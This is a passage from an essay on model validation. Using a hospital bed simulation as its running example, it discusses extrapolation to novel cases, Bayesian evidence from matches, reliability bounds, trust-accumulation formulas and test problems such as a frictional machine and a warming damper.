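The obvious objection to the argument by Oreskes and colleagues is that it sets too strict a standard for practical decisions. They extend it to every general claim about the natural world, including claims that engineers rely on daily, and someone deciding how many beds to provide does not need certainty. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, keeps the word "validation" but uses it to mean that a model performs well enough for its intended use, not that it is true. The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) accepts the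 case against "validation" and reports that American regulators now use "evaluation" instead, after earlier periods of using "history matching" and "quality assurance". Both sides accept that evidence for a model comes in degrees, so the remaining question is how much is enough for a given use.

The philosopher Wendy Parker holds that the central question in evaluating a model is whether it is adequate for a purpose, which depends on more than its resemblance to reality. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) adopts her view for mathematical models of social life and quotes her requirement that a model suit "a target, user, methodology, and background circumstances jointly".

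How far the bed program can be trusted depends on the question. If the planners ask only whether 100 admissions a day will fill all 400 beds, the answer is yes unless the average stay falls below four days, a third shorter than usual. The program can therefore be badly wrong about length of stay and still answer correctly. If they ask whether a field hospital with 200 beds will be enough, a much smaller error matters, because one extra day in the average stay leaves 100 patients without a bed. The five winters support using the program for the first question but give little support for using it for the second.

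### Evidence about a case nobody has seen

A claim that a simulation is adequate for a pandemic is still a claim about the pandemic, which leads to a puzzle that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To extend a finding from one case to another, we need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if we knew enough about the second case to establish that, we might not need to extrapolate.

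Steel's solution, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, is to compare the two cases only at the steps of the mechanism where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer far more readily in rats than in mice. Toxicologists can learn which animal is the better guide to the risk in humans by comparing how the livers of all three species process the chemical, without having to expose people to it.

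The hospital planners could do something similar. The program's bookkeeping needs no check, but the discharge step is doubtful. They can learn about it from places the virus reached first and from the week when a flood closed 150 of their own beds. The method works only for steps that somebody has thought to list, and in an unprecedented event the list may omit the important one.

Mättig, a particle physicist, states a stricter rule, that a simulation supplies only hypotheses outside the region that measurements have probed. But he also describes how physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, go beyond that region. To measure electrons at higher energies than they have been able to calibrate against, they compare the simulated and measured patterns of energy that electrons deposit in the detector. They trust this extrapolation because the theory behind it is precise,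 and are more cautious about radiation from quarks and gluons, which is harder to calculate. They also assume that a correction that was small in the tested region will stay small outside it.

The assumption about small corrections is the weak point. It would fail in the hospital, where patients who can't be discharged to care homes cause little trouble in an ordinary winter but are a major cause of overcrowding in a pandemic. A similar problem arose in physics in 1995, when physicists found more high-energy jets (sprays of particles from a collision) than they expected. The excess grew with energy, and some thought it meant that quarks were made of smaller parts. Cross-checks with other measurements traced it to a poor description of the proton's internal structure.

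In climate science, Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn argued in 2017 that a good fit with past data is too weak by itself to support a projection. They add two considerations, robustness (models built in different ways give the same result) and coherence with background knowledge, such as established physics. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) shows what each can contribute.

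Robustness contributes less than the number of models suggests. Climate models rest on the same incomplete knowledge, face the same limits on computing and often share components, so they can share errors that averaging more models doesn't remove. Sansom and colleagues allow for this by supposing that the real climate differs from the models' consensus by a typical amount κσ, where σ is the spread among the models and κ is at least 1. Setting κ to 1 treats the Earth as one more climate model. Scientists could in principle estimate the shared error for the past from a very long record, but there is no record of the future, so the size of the shared error there is an assumption. The choice of κ in effect reflects how much the modeller doubts steps 2 and 3 of the argument.

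Knowledge of the mechanism can give stronger support for conclusions about unobserved conditions. Sansom and colleagues use 13 climate models. In part of the Canadian Arctic, the warming each model simulates depends on the climate it simulates for 1975 to 2005. They apply this relationship to the real Arctic because it has a physical explanation as well as appearing in the models. Ice reflects sunlight that open water absorbs, so the amount of sea ice at the start affects how much warming follows. Combining the relationship with observations of the past climate lowered the projected temperature by more than 2°C in some regions and cut the uncertainty about warming by up to 30 percent.

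Many users of a simulation can't follow its mechanisms, and some programs are too complex for anyone to check line by line. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argue that people can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, called computational reliabilism, the evidence that a process is reliable includes verification and validation, robustness tests, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

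Whether a program is right "most of the time" depends on which cases we count. The bed program is reliable in winters but has no record in pandemics. It might be more relevant to count how often the team that built the program has been right when forecasting conditions beyond its data. A team with a good record at this would deserve some trust in a new case, but few organisations are likely to have kept the records.

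### Errors that cancel and rivals that fit

The planners assumed that patients stay six days however busy the hospital is. Suppose instead that busy staff take longer to arrange discharges, so that the average stay is five days plus one day for every 50 daily admissions. Or suppose that busy doctors send people home sooner, and the average stay is seven days minus one day for every 50 daily admissions. The three rules require these numbers of beds:

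| Rule for the average stay | 40 admissions a day | 50 a day | 60 a day | 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always six days | 240 | 300 | 360 | 600 |
| Longer when busy | 232 | 300 | 372 | 700 |
| Shorter when busy | 248 | 300 | 348 | 500 |

Across the tested range, the fixed rule never differs from either of the others by more than 3.4 percent. If stays actually lengthen when the hospital is busy, the planners' program will still match every winter to within its 5 percent error, but its estimate for the pandemic will be 100 beds too low.

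Mättig gives the general form of this failure. Suppose an observed quantity follows α′·a(x) + β·b(x), but the modellers know only about a. If b has nearly the same shape as a over the tested range, α·a(x) will fit the data well, but the fitted α will also account for the effect of b. The error appears where the two shapes differ. In the row for longer stays, a(x) = x, b(x) = x², α′ = 5 and β = 1/50, but tuning the simpler program to the winter records gives an α of about 6.

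Oreskes and colleagues stress that modellers often have no way of knowing that such a cancellation has happened. Mättig agrees that they can't exclude it, but he thinks they usually find it eventually, through more precise data, a wider range of conditions or a second method of measuring the same parameter. The planners could use at least two of these now. Under the lengthening rule, their program's estimate would be 8 beds too high in the quietest winter and 12 too low in the busiest, which they would miss if they looked only at the size of the average error. In the discharge records, stays would average 5.8 days in the quietest winter and 6.2 in the busiest. A planner who had only the total bed count would have no way of knowing that errors had cancelled.

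The table also shows what philosophers call underdetermination, where several models fit the same data. Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can then choose between the models only on other grounds, such as simplicity, and see little evidence that the world is simple. Simplicity would favour the rule of six days, but that is no reason to build for 600 patients instead of 700. Mättig denies that the problem is permanent, since further measurements normally distinguish between the models. Both may be right, because physicists can wait for more data, while the planners may have to order a field hospital this month.

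When planners can't tell which of the models that fit their data is right, they can run all of them. Under all three rules, 400 beds are too few, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which rule is true. The rules give different results on whether 200 extra beds would be enough, so the planners can't answer that question from their data. Agreement among the three is still weaker evidence than it looks, because other rules that nobody wrote down might also fit. For example, none of the three includes care homes that refuse patients.

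### Tuned matches and predicted ones

If someone tuned the program until it matched the winters, the match may seem to prove nothing. Groundwater modellers have tried to get round this problem by adjusting a model to fit part of their data, then comparing it with the rest. Oreskes and colleagues report that the model usually fits the rest poorly and the modellers then adjust it again, so they end up using all the data for tuning. Oreskes and colleagues say such models have "forced empirical adequacy", adapting a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who calls a theory empirically adequate if it fits what people can observe. They also cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater forecasts and found that none of the models had accurately predicted the future. Typically, either the modellers' basic picture of the system was wrong or the system changed in a way they hadn't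 anticipated.

*Prediction*, a conference paper on three policy simulations, compares how well each fitted past data with how well it forecast what came next. It treats a good historical fit as a favourable sign, but finds that forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome could expose weaknesses that modellers might miss if they built the model using all the data. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

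Philosophers disagree about whether a successful prediction supports a model more than a fit to facts already known. One side says that the logical relation between a model and a fact is the same whichever came first. The other says that a modeller who has already seen the fact can arrange for the model to fit it. A planner can usefully ask how much freedom the tuning allowed. The bed program has one adjustable number, the length of stay, and five winters of 90 days provide 450 daily counts to match. Tuning guarantees that the program gets the average level about right, so that part of the match is no evidence for the program. But adjusting one number couldn't make the program match the daily rises and falls if real bed counts didn't move in proportion to admissions. A program with 400 adjustable numbers could have matched almost any set of counts.

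Withholding the fifth winter would therefore protect the planners against overfitting, but it would not test how the simulation handles the pandemic, because the fifth winter also had free beds. Even a genuine prediction of withheld data may not test the mechanism that matters.

Oreskes and colleagues therefore recommend varied tests, even in circumstances very different from those expected at the site. Some of the scientists planning the tests for Yucca Mountain disagreed. They argued that testing a model in areas that don't matter for the regulations wastes resources and can lead people to reject a model that is good enough for the job. Their argument is fair when the job is well defined and the conditions are known, but much less convincing when the user doesn't know which conditions will arise. Someone planning only for ordinary winters could reasonably ignore the week of the flood, but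 someone planning for the pandemic may learn more from that week than from all five winters.

### When the numbers fail and the ranking holds

A simulation's agreement with routine cases can support conclusions about a novel one under four conditions. Planners need reasons, apart from that agreement, to think that no new factor becomes dominant between the tested cases and the novel one. The uncertain parts of the model must stay within conditions where someone has tested them, even if the scenario as a whole does not. The agreement should come from a test that a model with the relevant fault would probably have failed, and probability theory can quantify this requirement. The decision must also tolerate the error that remains. A rise from 60 to 64 admissions a day, with enough nurses and free beds, meets these conditions fairly well.

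A simulation may rank options correctly even when its predictions are inaccurate. Suppose a stadium simulation predicts evacuation times P₁ and P₂ for two plans, and the real times are P₁ + e₁ and P₂ + e₂. If P₁ is the shorter prediction, the first plan is faster whenever e₁ − e₂ is smaller than P₂ − P₁, so the errors can be large as long as they are similar.

For example, suppose a simulation predicts that a crowd will take 20 minutes to leave through four equal exits. Planners compare opening a fifth exit with widening the existing four by a fifth. If people spread evenly across the exits, the fifth exit cuts the predicted time to 16 minutes and the wider exits cut it to 16.7. If the simulation left out a five-minute delay before anyone moves, the real times are 21 and 21.7 minutes. Both predictions are five minutes too short, but the fifth exit is still faster.

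Other errors affect one option more than the other. If only a tenth of the crowd uses the unfamiliar fifth exit, the evacuation takes 18 minutes. Widening the old exits, which everyone already uses, still brings the time to 16.7 minutes and is now the better plan. A ranking is least secure when only one option depends on people doing something new, because the simulation's error about their behaviour then affects only that option.

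Climate scientists make a related assumption when they treat a model's error as roughly constant over time, so that the simulated change can be right even if the starting temperature is wrong. Sansom and colleagues describe this as one of the standard alternatives to weighting models by their past accuracy. They note that such weighting can give less reliable results than treating all the models equally if the weights don't reflect the models' real skill at projection. Both approaches rely on assumptions about future error that past data can't justify.

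A planner can sometimes know the direction of a model's error without knowing its size. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, explains how to use this in an a fortiori argument, which shows that a conclusion holds even more strongly in the real case. If policy A is better than its rivals under some condition X, X is a boundary on the real situation, and reality departs from X only in ways that favour A, then A is better in reality. Hodges calls a model bad if data contradict it or if it has never been properly tested against data, and he says most models of military combat are bad in this sense.

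Hodges's example concerns spare parts for the American Air Force. The standard models assume that parts fail more predictably than decades of records show. If a supply system that responds quickly to failures beats one that relies on forecasting them even under this assumption, it should have a larger advantage in reality, where failures are harder to forecast. Hodges describes a similar use of JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by bad luck. A weapon that does poorly in JANUS will probably do worse in battle, so analysts can use the simulation to reject a weapon but not to recommend one.

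The argument depends on knowing that reality differs from the model in only one direction, and this knowledge has to come from outside the model. Hodges allows analysts to check the direction by changing the model's settings only if unknown settings are the model's sole defect. Otherwise they must appeal to common sense about the world, which gets harder as the model becomes more complicated and obscure. The hospital planners can't use this argument with a six-day stay, since a pandemic might lengthen or shorten stays. They could use it with a five-day stay if doctors were confident that stays would be no shorter. The program would then give at least 500 beds, and the case for extra capacity would hold without anyone trusting the figure of 600.

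### Exploration and prediction

*Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) describes validation as fairly straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data. The military planners it was written for often have neither. One response is to stop using the simulation to make predictions. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) treats a run as a computational experiment, which shows what would follow if a particular set of guesses were true. Analysts run many such experiments with different guesses and look for conclusions that hold across them.

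Hofmann's *Reasoning Beyond Predictive Validity* (2015) gives the fullest defence of this practice for decisions about people. He observes that commanders have always had to choose from an incomplete list of imagined futures. They overlook some things that could happen, dismiss others as implausible and believe in some that could never happen. A simulation can add to the list, because recognising a plausible sequence of events is much easier than inventing one. Such a run is useful even without a record of successful predictions, because it brings something to the staff's attention that they can then judge with what they already know. The official who noticed that the stadium's simulated crowd all moved at one speed, and thought of people who need a ramp, was using a simulation in much this way.

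Hofmann also thinks it unreasonable to hold practical decisions to the standards of science, since decisions, unlike scientific inquiry, have deadlines. But he accepts that plausibility is weak evidence. He defines a plausible run as one that experts find believable and that nothing yet refutes, and experts can find two contradictory runs plausible at once. When a simulation has no record of prediction, he calls it "extremely weak" reasoning to treat a run as confirmation of what the staff already expect.

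A simulation can suggest only possibilities that its rules allow. If the planners fix every stay at six days, the bed program will never produce a ward full of recovered patients with nowhere to go. Hodges also warns that most surprising results from a bad model turn out to be errors in the data or code, or side effects of an arbitrary assumption. He holds that such a model gives insight only into its own assumptions. If it helps, it does so by prompting someone to learn about the world.

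Hodges has no objection to building a model purely to organise ideas, but he doubts that policy analysts ever do so, because he had yet to see a policy model "built without some intent to influence decisions". Once analysts use the model to give advice, they need a different justification. Oreskes and colleagues worry that a model may confirm its users' biases, and they suggest using models to challenge established views. Hofmann describes how easily confidence grows without new evidence. When military staffs have time to work out a plan in great detail, some begin to believe that events will follow it.

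Treating the share of successful runs as a probability is an easy way to make this mistake. Suppose the hospital planners run the program 1,000 times for the pandemic, with average stays spread evenly between five and nine days. A field hospital with 200 beds is enough in 250 of the runs, so someone reports a 25 percent chance that it will be enough. If the planners had spread the stays between four and seven days instead, the figure would have been 67 percent. Both percentages depend on the range the planners chose and are not evidence about the virus. The runs do show that the field hospital is large enough only if the average stay is six days or less. The planners can ask doctors in cities where the virus has already arrived whether stays are that short.

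## What probability theory and test problems with known answers show

A match between a simulation's output and a known answer should raise confidence in the simulation only to the extent that a faulty simulation would probably have got the answer wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase. It takes experiments to find out whether people revise their trust in roughly this way.

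### How much a match is worth

Suppose that before checking any records, the hospital planners think the bed program is as likely as not to be adequate for the pandemic, meaning accurate enough to decide about the field hospital. An adequate program would match the ordinary winters with probability 0.9, a little short of certainty because hospital records contain mistakes. An inadequate program would match them with probability 0.8, because most faults that matter in a pandemic stay hidden while the hospital has free beds. After a match, the probability that the program is adequate is

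(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The match has raised the planners' confidence by three percentage points. They began with odds of 1 to 1 that the program was adequate, and the match multiplied those odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how often an adequate program would produce the evidence divided by how often an inadequate one would.

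Suppose the planners check the program against the week when a flood closed 150 beds. An adequate program would match that week with probability 0.9 and an inadequate one with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one match raises the probability that the program is adequate from 0.5 to 0.9.

Planners learn more from failures on routine cases than from successes. An adequate program misses the ordinary winters with probability 0.1 and an inadequate one with probability 0.2, so a miss halves the odds that the program is adequate and lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.33.

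Ten matching winters may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If each winter multiplied the odds by 1.125, ten of them would bring the probability that the program is adequate to 0.76, and 19 would do as much as the flood week. But this calculation is right only if passing one winter makes a program no more likely to pass the next, and a program whose only fault appears when the wards are full will match every ordinary winter. Suppose that 80 percent of inadequate programs and 90 percent of adequate ones match every winter, and that the rest miss every winter. The first winter then rules out every program that would ever miss, so the probability is still 0.53 after ten winters. Real winters differ a little, so the right figure for ten of them lies somewhere between 0.53 and 0.76.

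The strength of the winter check as evidence about the pandemic depends on how easily a wrong program could pass it. The planners can investigate this by building wrong programs on purpose and testing them. The two rival rules for the length of stay, under which patients stay longer or shorter when the hospital is busy, both reproduce the winters to within 5 percent. If all inadequate programs were like these two, they would pass about as often as adequate ones, and passing would be almost no evidence that a program is adequate for the pandemic.

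The same exercise shows the limits of the flood week, which tests what happens when beds run out but not what happens when care homes refuse infectious patients. A match therefore does little to rule out programs that are wrong about care homes. Suppose that half of the inadequate programs are wrong about crowding and pass the flood check with probability 0.1, and the other half are wrong about care homes and pass with probability 0.8. An inadequate program then passes with probability 0.45 on average, and a match raises the planners' confidence to 0.67 instead of 0.90.

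The result also depends on the starting probability. Planners who initially gave the program only a 10 percent chance of being adequate would reach 50 percent after it passed the original version of the flood check and 11 percent after it matched the winters.

### Counting successes

Some users ignore the mechanism and rely on the record. If a simulation has been right in all n cases, they can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If it fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent level. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

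After 1,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. The approximation is too rough for five winters, but the exact equation gives 45 percent. Five winters without a failure are therefore compatible with a program that fails in nearly half of all winters. Counting the 450 days separately would make the bound look much lower, but the days are not independent cases, because most of the patients on one day were also there the day before.

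The bound also applies only to new cases drawn from the same mix as the old ones. If an extreme event makes up one case in 10,000, and a simulation always fails on it but never fails otherwise, the overall failure rate is 0.01 percent, far below the bound of 0.3 percent. There is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 cases include no extreme event, so most users would see a perfect record. They would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once.

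The bound can still be useful after a modest change in the mix of cases. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as before, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. With 1,000 successes and k = 10, the bound rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. But if an extreme event made up one case in 10,000 and the simulation is now used only to plan for that event, k is 10,000 and the record puts no limit on the failure rate.

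### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

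Testers can also try to predict a program's final reliability from how fast it improves as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that if this trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

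*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testing has diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for about 70 times the estimate by the 130th. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

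Littlewood and Strigini's second warning, which bears more directly on novel scenarios, was that test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and then calculate its reliability in another. The same operating system, for example, was much more reliable at some sites than at others. Engineers could not even describe how demanding an environment was in a way that let them compare it with another.

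Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that cheaper computing had made very long test runs feasible. The main doubts were now whether the test set-up reproduces real conditions and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. The limit on what anyone can establish depends on the system and on what engineers already know about similar systems, and the two researchers rejected the common reading that their work had set a fixed numerical limit.

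That last point matters for simulations because the 1993 calculations mostly count a program's failures without considering how it works, and a planner usually knows something about how it works. Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out that software often goes from right to wrong without warning, so success on two neighbouring inputs doesn't guarantee success on an input between them. Falling bodies and bed counts in ordinary winters usually behave more smoothly.

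### Carrying a test from one regime to another

Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, worked out what a user must know before a test in one set of conditions can count in another. They score how well the model fits the real system in each case, then compare a regime where engineers can run experiments with one where they can't. Let d be the largest difference between the regimes in the proportion of cases that fall below any given score. If d is 0.3, for example, and 5 percent of winter days score below the pass mark, up to 35 percent of pandemic days might.

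Their theorem gives a valid test for the new regime from data collected in the old one, with known limits on the chances of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the model. The test requires the user to already have a small upper bound on d. If a customer wants 95 percent of cases in the new regime to reach the required score, d must be below 0.05, because the theorem's safety margin grows without limit as d approaches that value.

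Engineers can estimate d from data only if the data include samples from the new regime. According to Scovel and Steinwart's formula, about 3,500 such samples are enough to estimate d to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. They expect that a test would need far fewer samples from the new regime than from the old one, which helps when observations of the novel case are expensive but not when there are none. The planners would then have to get their limit on d from knowledge of the mechanism, which brings them back to the extrapolator's circle.

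### A formula for accumulating trust

The physicist Didier Sornette and several co-workers tried to write down how scientists come to trust a model over many tests. In Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, the user begins with a number V that stands for trust in the model and can set it to 1 for a new model. After each test, the user multiplies V by a factor F:

V(after) / V(before) = F(p/q, c).

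Here p is a grade for how well the model's prediction fits the observation, and q is a reference grade for how well other conceivable models might do. A ratio p/q above 1 raises trust, and one below 1 lowers it. The novelty of the test, c, measures how far it explores conditions that could reveal flaws the earlier tests could not. The level of trust after each test becomes the starting value for the next, so the final level is the product of all the factors.

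The simplest version is F = (p/q)ᶜ. With c = 1 it works much like the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and a larger c magnifies the effect of the test in either direction. For their examples Sornette and colleagues prefer a version that levels off:

F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴,

where tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens out at 1. They suggest a ratio p/q of 0.1 for a poor fit, 1 for a marginal one and 10 for a good one, and values of c from 1 for a marginally useful test to 100 for an important one. The formula then gives these multipliers:

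| Novelty of the test (c) | Poor fit | Marginal fit | Good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 1 | 2.9 |

No single success can triple the user's trust, but one failure on a novel test can almost destroy it. After a poor fit on a test with c = 10, it would take seven good fits at the same level of novelty to restore the lost trust. Sornette and colleagues chose this asymmetry to reflect how a reputation builds slowly but can collapse suddenly.

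To apply the formula to repeats of the same experiment, a user should pool the results into one test with the same c. Five ordinary winters are close to one test repeated five times. Pooled as a single test with c = 1, they multiply trust in the bed program by 1.16, and further ordinary winters would not raise that figure.

Choosing c is difficult because the user can't know how novel a test is without already understanding which conditions could expose the model's flaws. Sornette and colleagues call setting c in advance "a difficult and key step" and describe c as a weighting based on judgement, about which experts will probably disagree. If each success counts separately, five with c = 1 roughly double the user's trust, while five with c = 10 multiply it by more than 80. The shape of the formula matters just as much as the choice of c. A good fit on a test with c = 10 multiplies trust by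 2.4 in the version that levels off and by 10 billion in the simple one.

Sornette and colleagues' main example is quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales. They credit it with seven famous experimental successes, mostly with c = 100, and arrive at a total multiplier of about 1,400. But they set those values long after the results were in, when everyone knew which experiments had mattered. A planner has to choose c before seeing the results, for tests whose connection to the novel case is itself in doubt. There is also no scale for judging whether 1,400 is enough, and Sornette and colleagues accept that the threshold is subjective.

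Bayes' rule also needs a judgement about each test, but a more clearly defined one, the probability that a wrong model would pass. The planners could estimate this probability by running deliberately wrong models through the test. They have no comparable way to set c, so the formula that uses c is more useful as a reminder to record why each test should count as new.

Sornette, Davis and colleagues reply to Oreskes and colleagues in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) that statisticians have long taught that no test can prove a hypothesis true, and that trust in a model grows as it survives more tests that could have rejected it. This leaves open how much passing routine tests should increase trust in the model for a novel case.

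### A machine with friction

Test problems are another way to study that question. A researcher invents a small world with known laws, gives a modeller an imperfect model and noisy data from part of that world, and compares the modeller's predictions with the truth.

One test problem with a known answer is a simple machine that turns effort into work. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses it to study model discrepancy, and *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a talk on the same research, gives many of the numbers. The modeller assumes that work is proportional to effort, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses a growing share of its work to friction as effort rises. Its true output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), so its efficiency is 0.65 at very low effort and lower everywhere else.

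If the modeller ignores the discrepancy and tunes β to data for efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate settles at 0.565. More data makes the modeller surer of this wrong value. With 11 observations, the estimate is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so the true value is about three standard deviations away. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the true value is more than six standard deviations away. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts in the data. Efforts between 0.1 and 2 give 0.605, and efforts between 2 and 6 give 0.529.

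The effect on predictions follows from the two formulas:

| Effort | True output | Model with tuned β = 0.565 | Model with true β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 13.00 |

The tuned model is within 7 percent at the tested efforts shown, but it is 13 percent too high at an effort of 6 and 74 percent too high at 20. A model that used the machine's true efficiency but still ignored friction would predict the novel cases even worse (last column), because the tuned efficiency, though wrong, partly makes up for the missing friction.

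O'Hagan's other example is closer to the planners' problem, because it concerns a peak that the data may not reach. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The modeller's formula has roughly the right shape, but the real cooling follows a different curve. The true peak temperature is 12.2, at time 2.2. Tuned to 91 observations from times 0.1 to 1, the model gives a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, at time 5. With observations from 0.2 to 2, the estimated peak temperature falls to 14.8 and its standard deviation to 0.4, so the estimate is closer to the truth but overstates its certainty more. The model places the peak about right only when the observations continue past the true peak.

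The standard remedy is to include the discrepancy in the statistical model. Each observation is then the sum of three things:

observation = βx + δ(x) + measurement error,

where δ(x) is the discrepancy at effort x. Statisticians usually represent δ by a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values at neighbouring points tend to be similar. In the basic version the curve is as likely to lie above zero as below it, and the data then pull it towards whatever shape fits.

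Adding a Gaussian process to the tuned model works well between the tested points. At an effort of 1.5, the predictions are right and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, which is outside the tested range, more data from within the range doesn't help. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to an average of zero, so the prediction is the same as the tuned model's, with a wider margin of error that may still be too narrow.

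The estimate of β also remains wrong, although the modeller is now less sure of it. It stays wrong because the data can't separate β from δ. At an effort of 4, the discrepancy δ must be −0.43 if β is 0.65 and +0.17 if β is 0.5. Any value of β fits every observation perfectly when paired with a suitable curve δ. Even with unlimited data, the modeller would learn only the sum of the simulation's output and δ, and only in the range where there are data.

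Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they gave the statistical model realistic information about the discrepancy, δ. An engineer knows that friction wastes no work when the machine is idle and wastes more as the effort rises. They used this knowledge, rather than the observations, to require that δ start at zero with zero slope and be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. O'Hagan says extrapolation also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

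### A damper that warms up

A correction added to a model's output also doesn't help a planner who needs a quantity that nobody has measured. The machine's friction term corrects the work done but gives no information about, say, the machine's temperature. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, instead put the uncertainty inside the unreliable part of the model, so that it affects every quantity the model calculates. They adopt the separation of reliable theory from weaker embedded models used by Moser and colleagues, who are from the same group.

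Their test problem is a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion, like a car's shock absorber. The modeller pulls the weight 4 units to one side and releases it. Newton's second law is the reliable theory. The embedded models are the usual simple ones, in which the spring pulls back in proportion to the displacement x and the damper resists in proportion to the speed. Together they give

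m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0,

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damping. The modeller has eight measurements of the weight's position after release for a mass of 1, used for tuning, and eight for a mass of 2, used as a check. The task is to predict the highest speed of a mass of 5. In the invented world, the fluid in the damper warms up as it absorbs energy and then resists less, so c is not really constant.

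Oliver and colleagues accept a model only if every observation is a plausible outcome of it. For each observation, they calculate the probability under the model of a result at least as unlikely as the one observed, and they reject the model if any of these probabilities is below about 0.05 or 0.01.

The exercise covers modellers with different amounts of background knowledge. One who is sure that the damping is constant tunes c and k and gets a close fit, with k near its true value of 3 and c near 0.8. But the model fails even on the data used to tune it. At three of the eight times, the observed mismatch has a probability of around one in a million or less under the model. Because the modeller believed that measurement error was the only source of error, they cannot explain the remaining gap or tell how large it will be at a mass of 5.

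Suppose instead that the modeller suspects the damping model but doesn't know what is wrong with it. Oliver and colleagues hold that no extrapolation is then justified, whatever the checks show. The modeller can describe the misfit statistically but has no reason to expect it to be the same or smaller at another mass.

After someone notices that the damper gets warm, the modeller lets c vary at random and uses the data to learn how much it varies. The observations at both masses are then plausible, with a lowest probability of about 0.4. The warmth also supports the hypothesis that heavier weights should feed energy into the damper more slowly, so that the fluid warms less and c varies less. If so, the variation learned at a mass of 1 is larger than a mass of 5 requires, and the prediction will be conservative.

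Oliver and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by retuning the model on only the data for a mass of 2. The standard deviation of c fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis implied. They next predicted the top speed at a mass of 5, and the true value fell well within the predicted range.

A modeller who merely distrusts the damping and one who has felt the damper get warm can use the same equations and data and get the same fit. Only the second has a reason, the warming, to believe that the error won't grow between the tests and the novel case. The warming supports that belief in only one direction. For a mass of 0.2, the same hypothesis implies that the damping varies more than it did in the tests, so the predicted range would be too narrow. The hospital planners have the same problem, since crowding makes the doubtful part of their program more variable as admissions rise.

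A model that fails the check can still be useful. At a mass of 5, with the true spring, constant damping of 0.8 gives a top speed of 2.66. Damping of 1.0, its strength when the fluid is as cool as its surroundings, gives 2.57. The two speeds differ by less than 4 percent because the weight reaches its top speed early, before the damper has had much effect. The rejected model would probably have been good enough for a rough decision. Oliver and colleagues agree that its errors need not be large. They object that the modeller could not have known this from the misfit alone, although someone with independent limits on the damping could have worked it out.

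For real systems, they recommend asking whether the prediction depends on something that barely affected the test results. If the top speed depended heavily on the damping and the measured positions did not, a good match with the positions would be no reason to trust the speed. They also recommend organising experiments as a pyramid, with many cheap tests of single parts at the base and a few expensive tests of the whole system at the top. The tests at the base are best for tuning, and those at the top are best for revealing unforeseen interactions. The hospital's discharge records belong near the base, and the flood week belongs near the top.

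### What the test problems leave out

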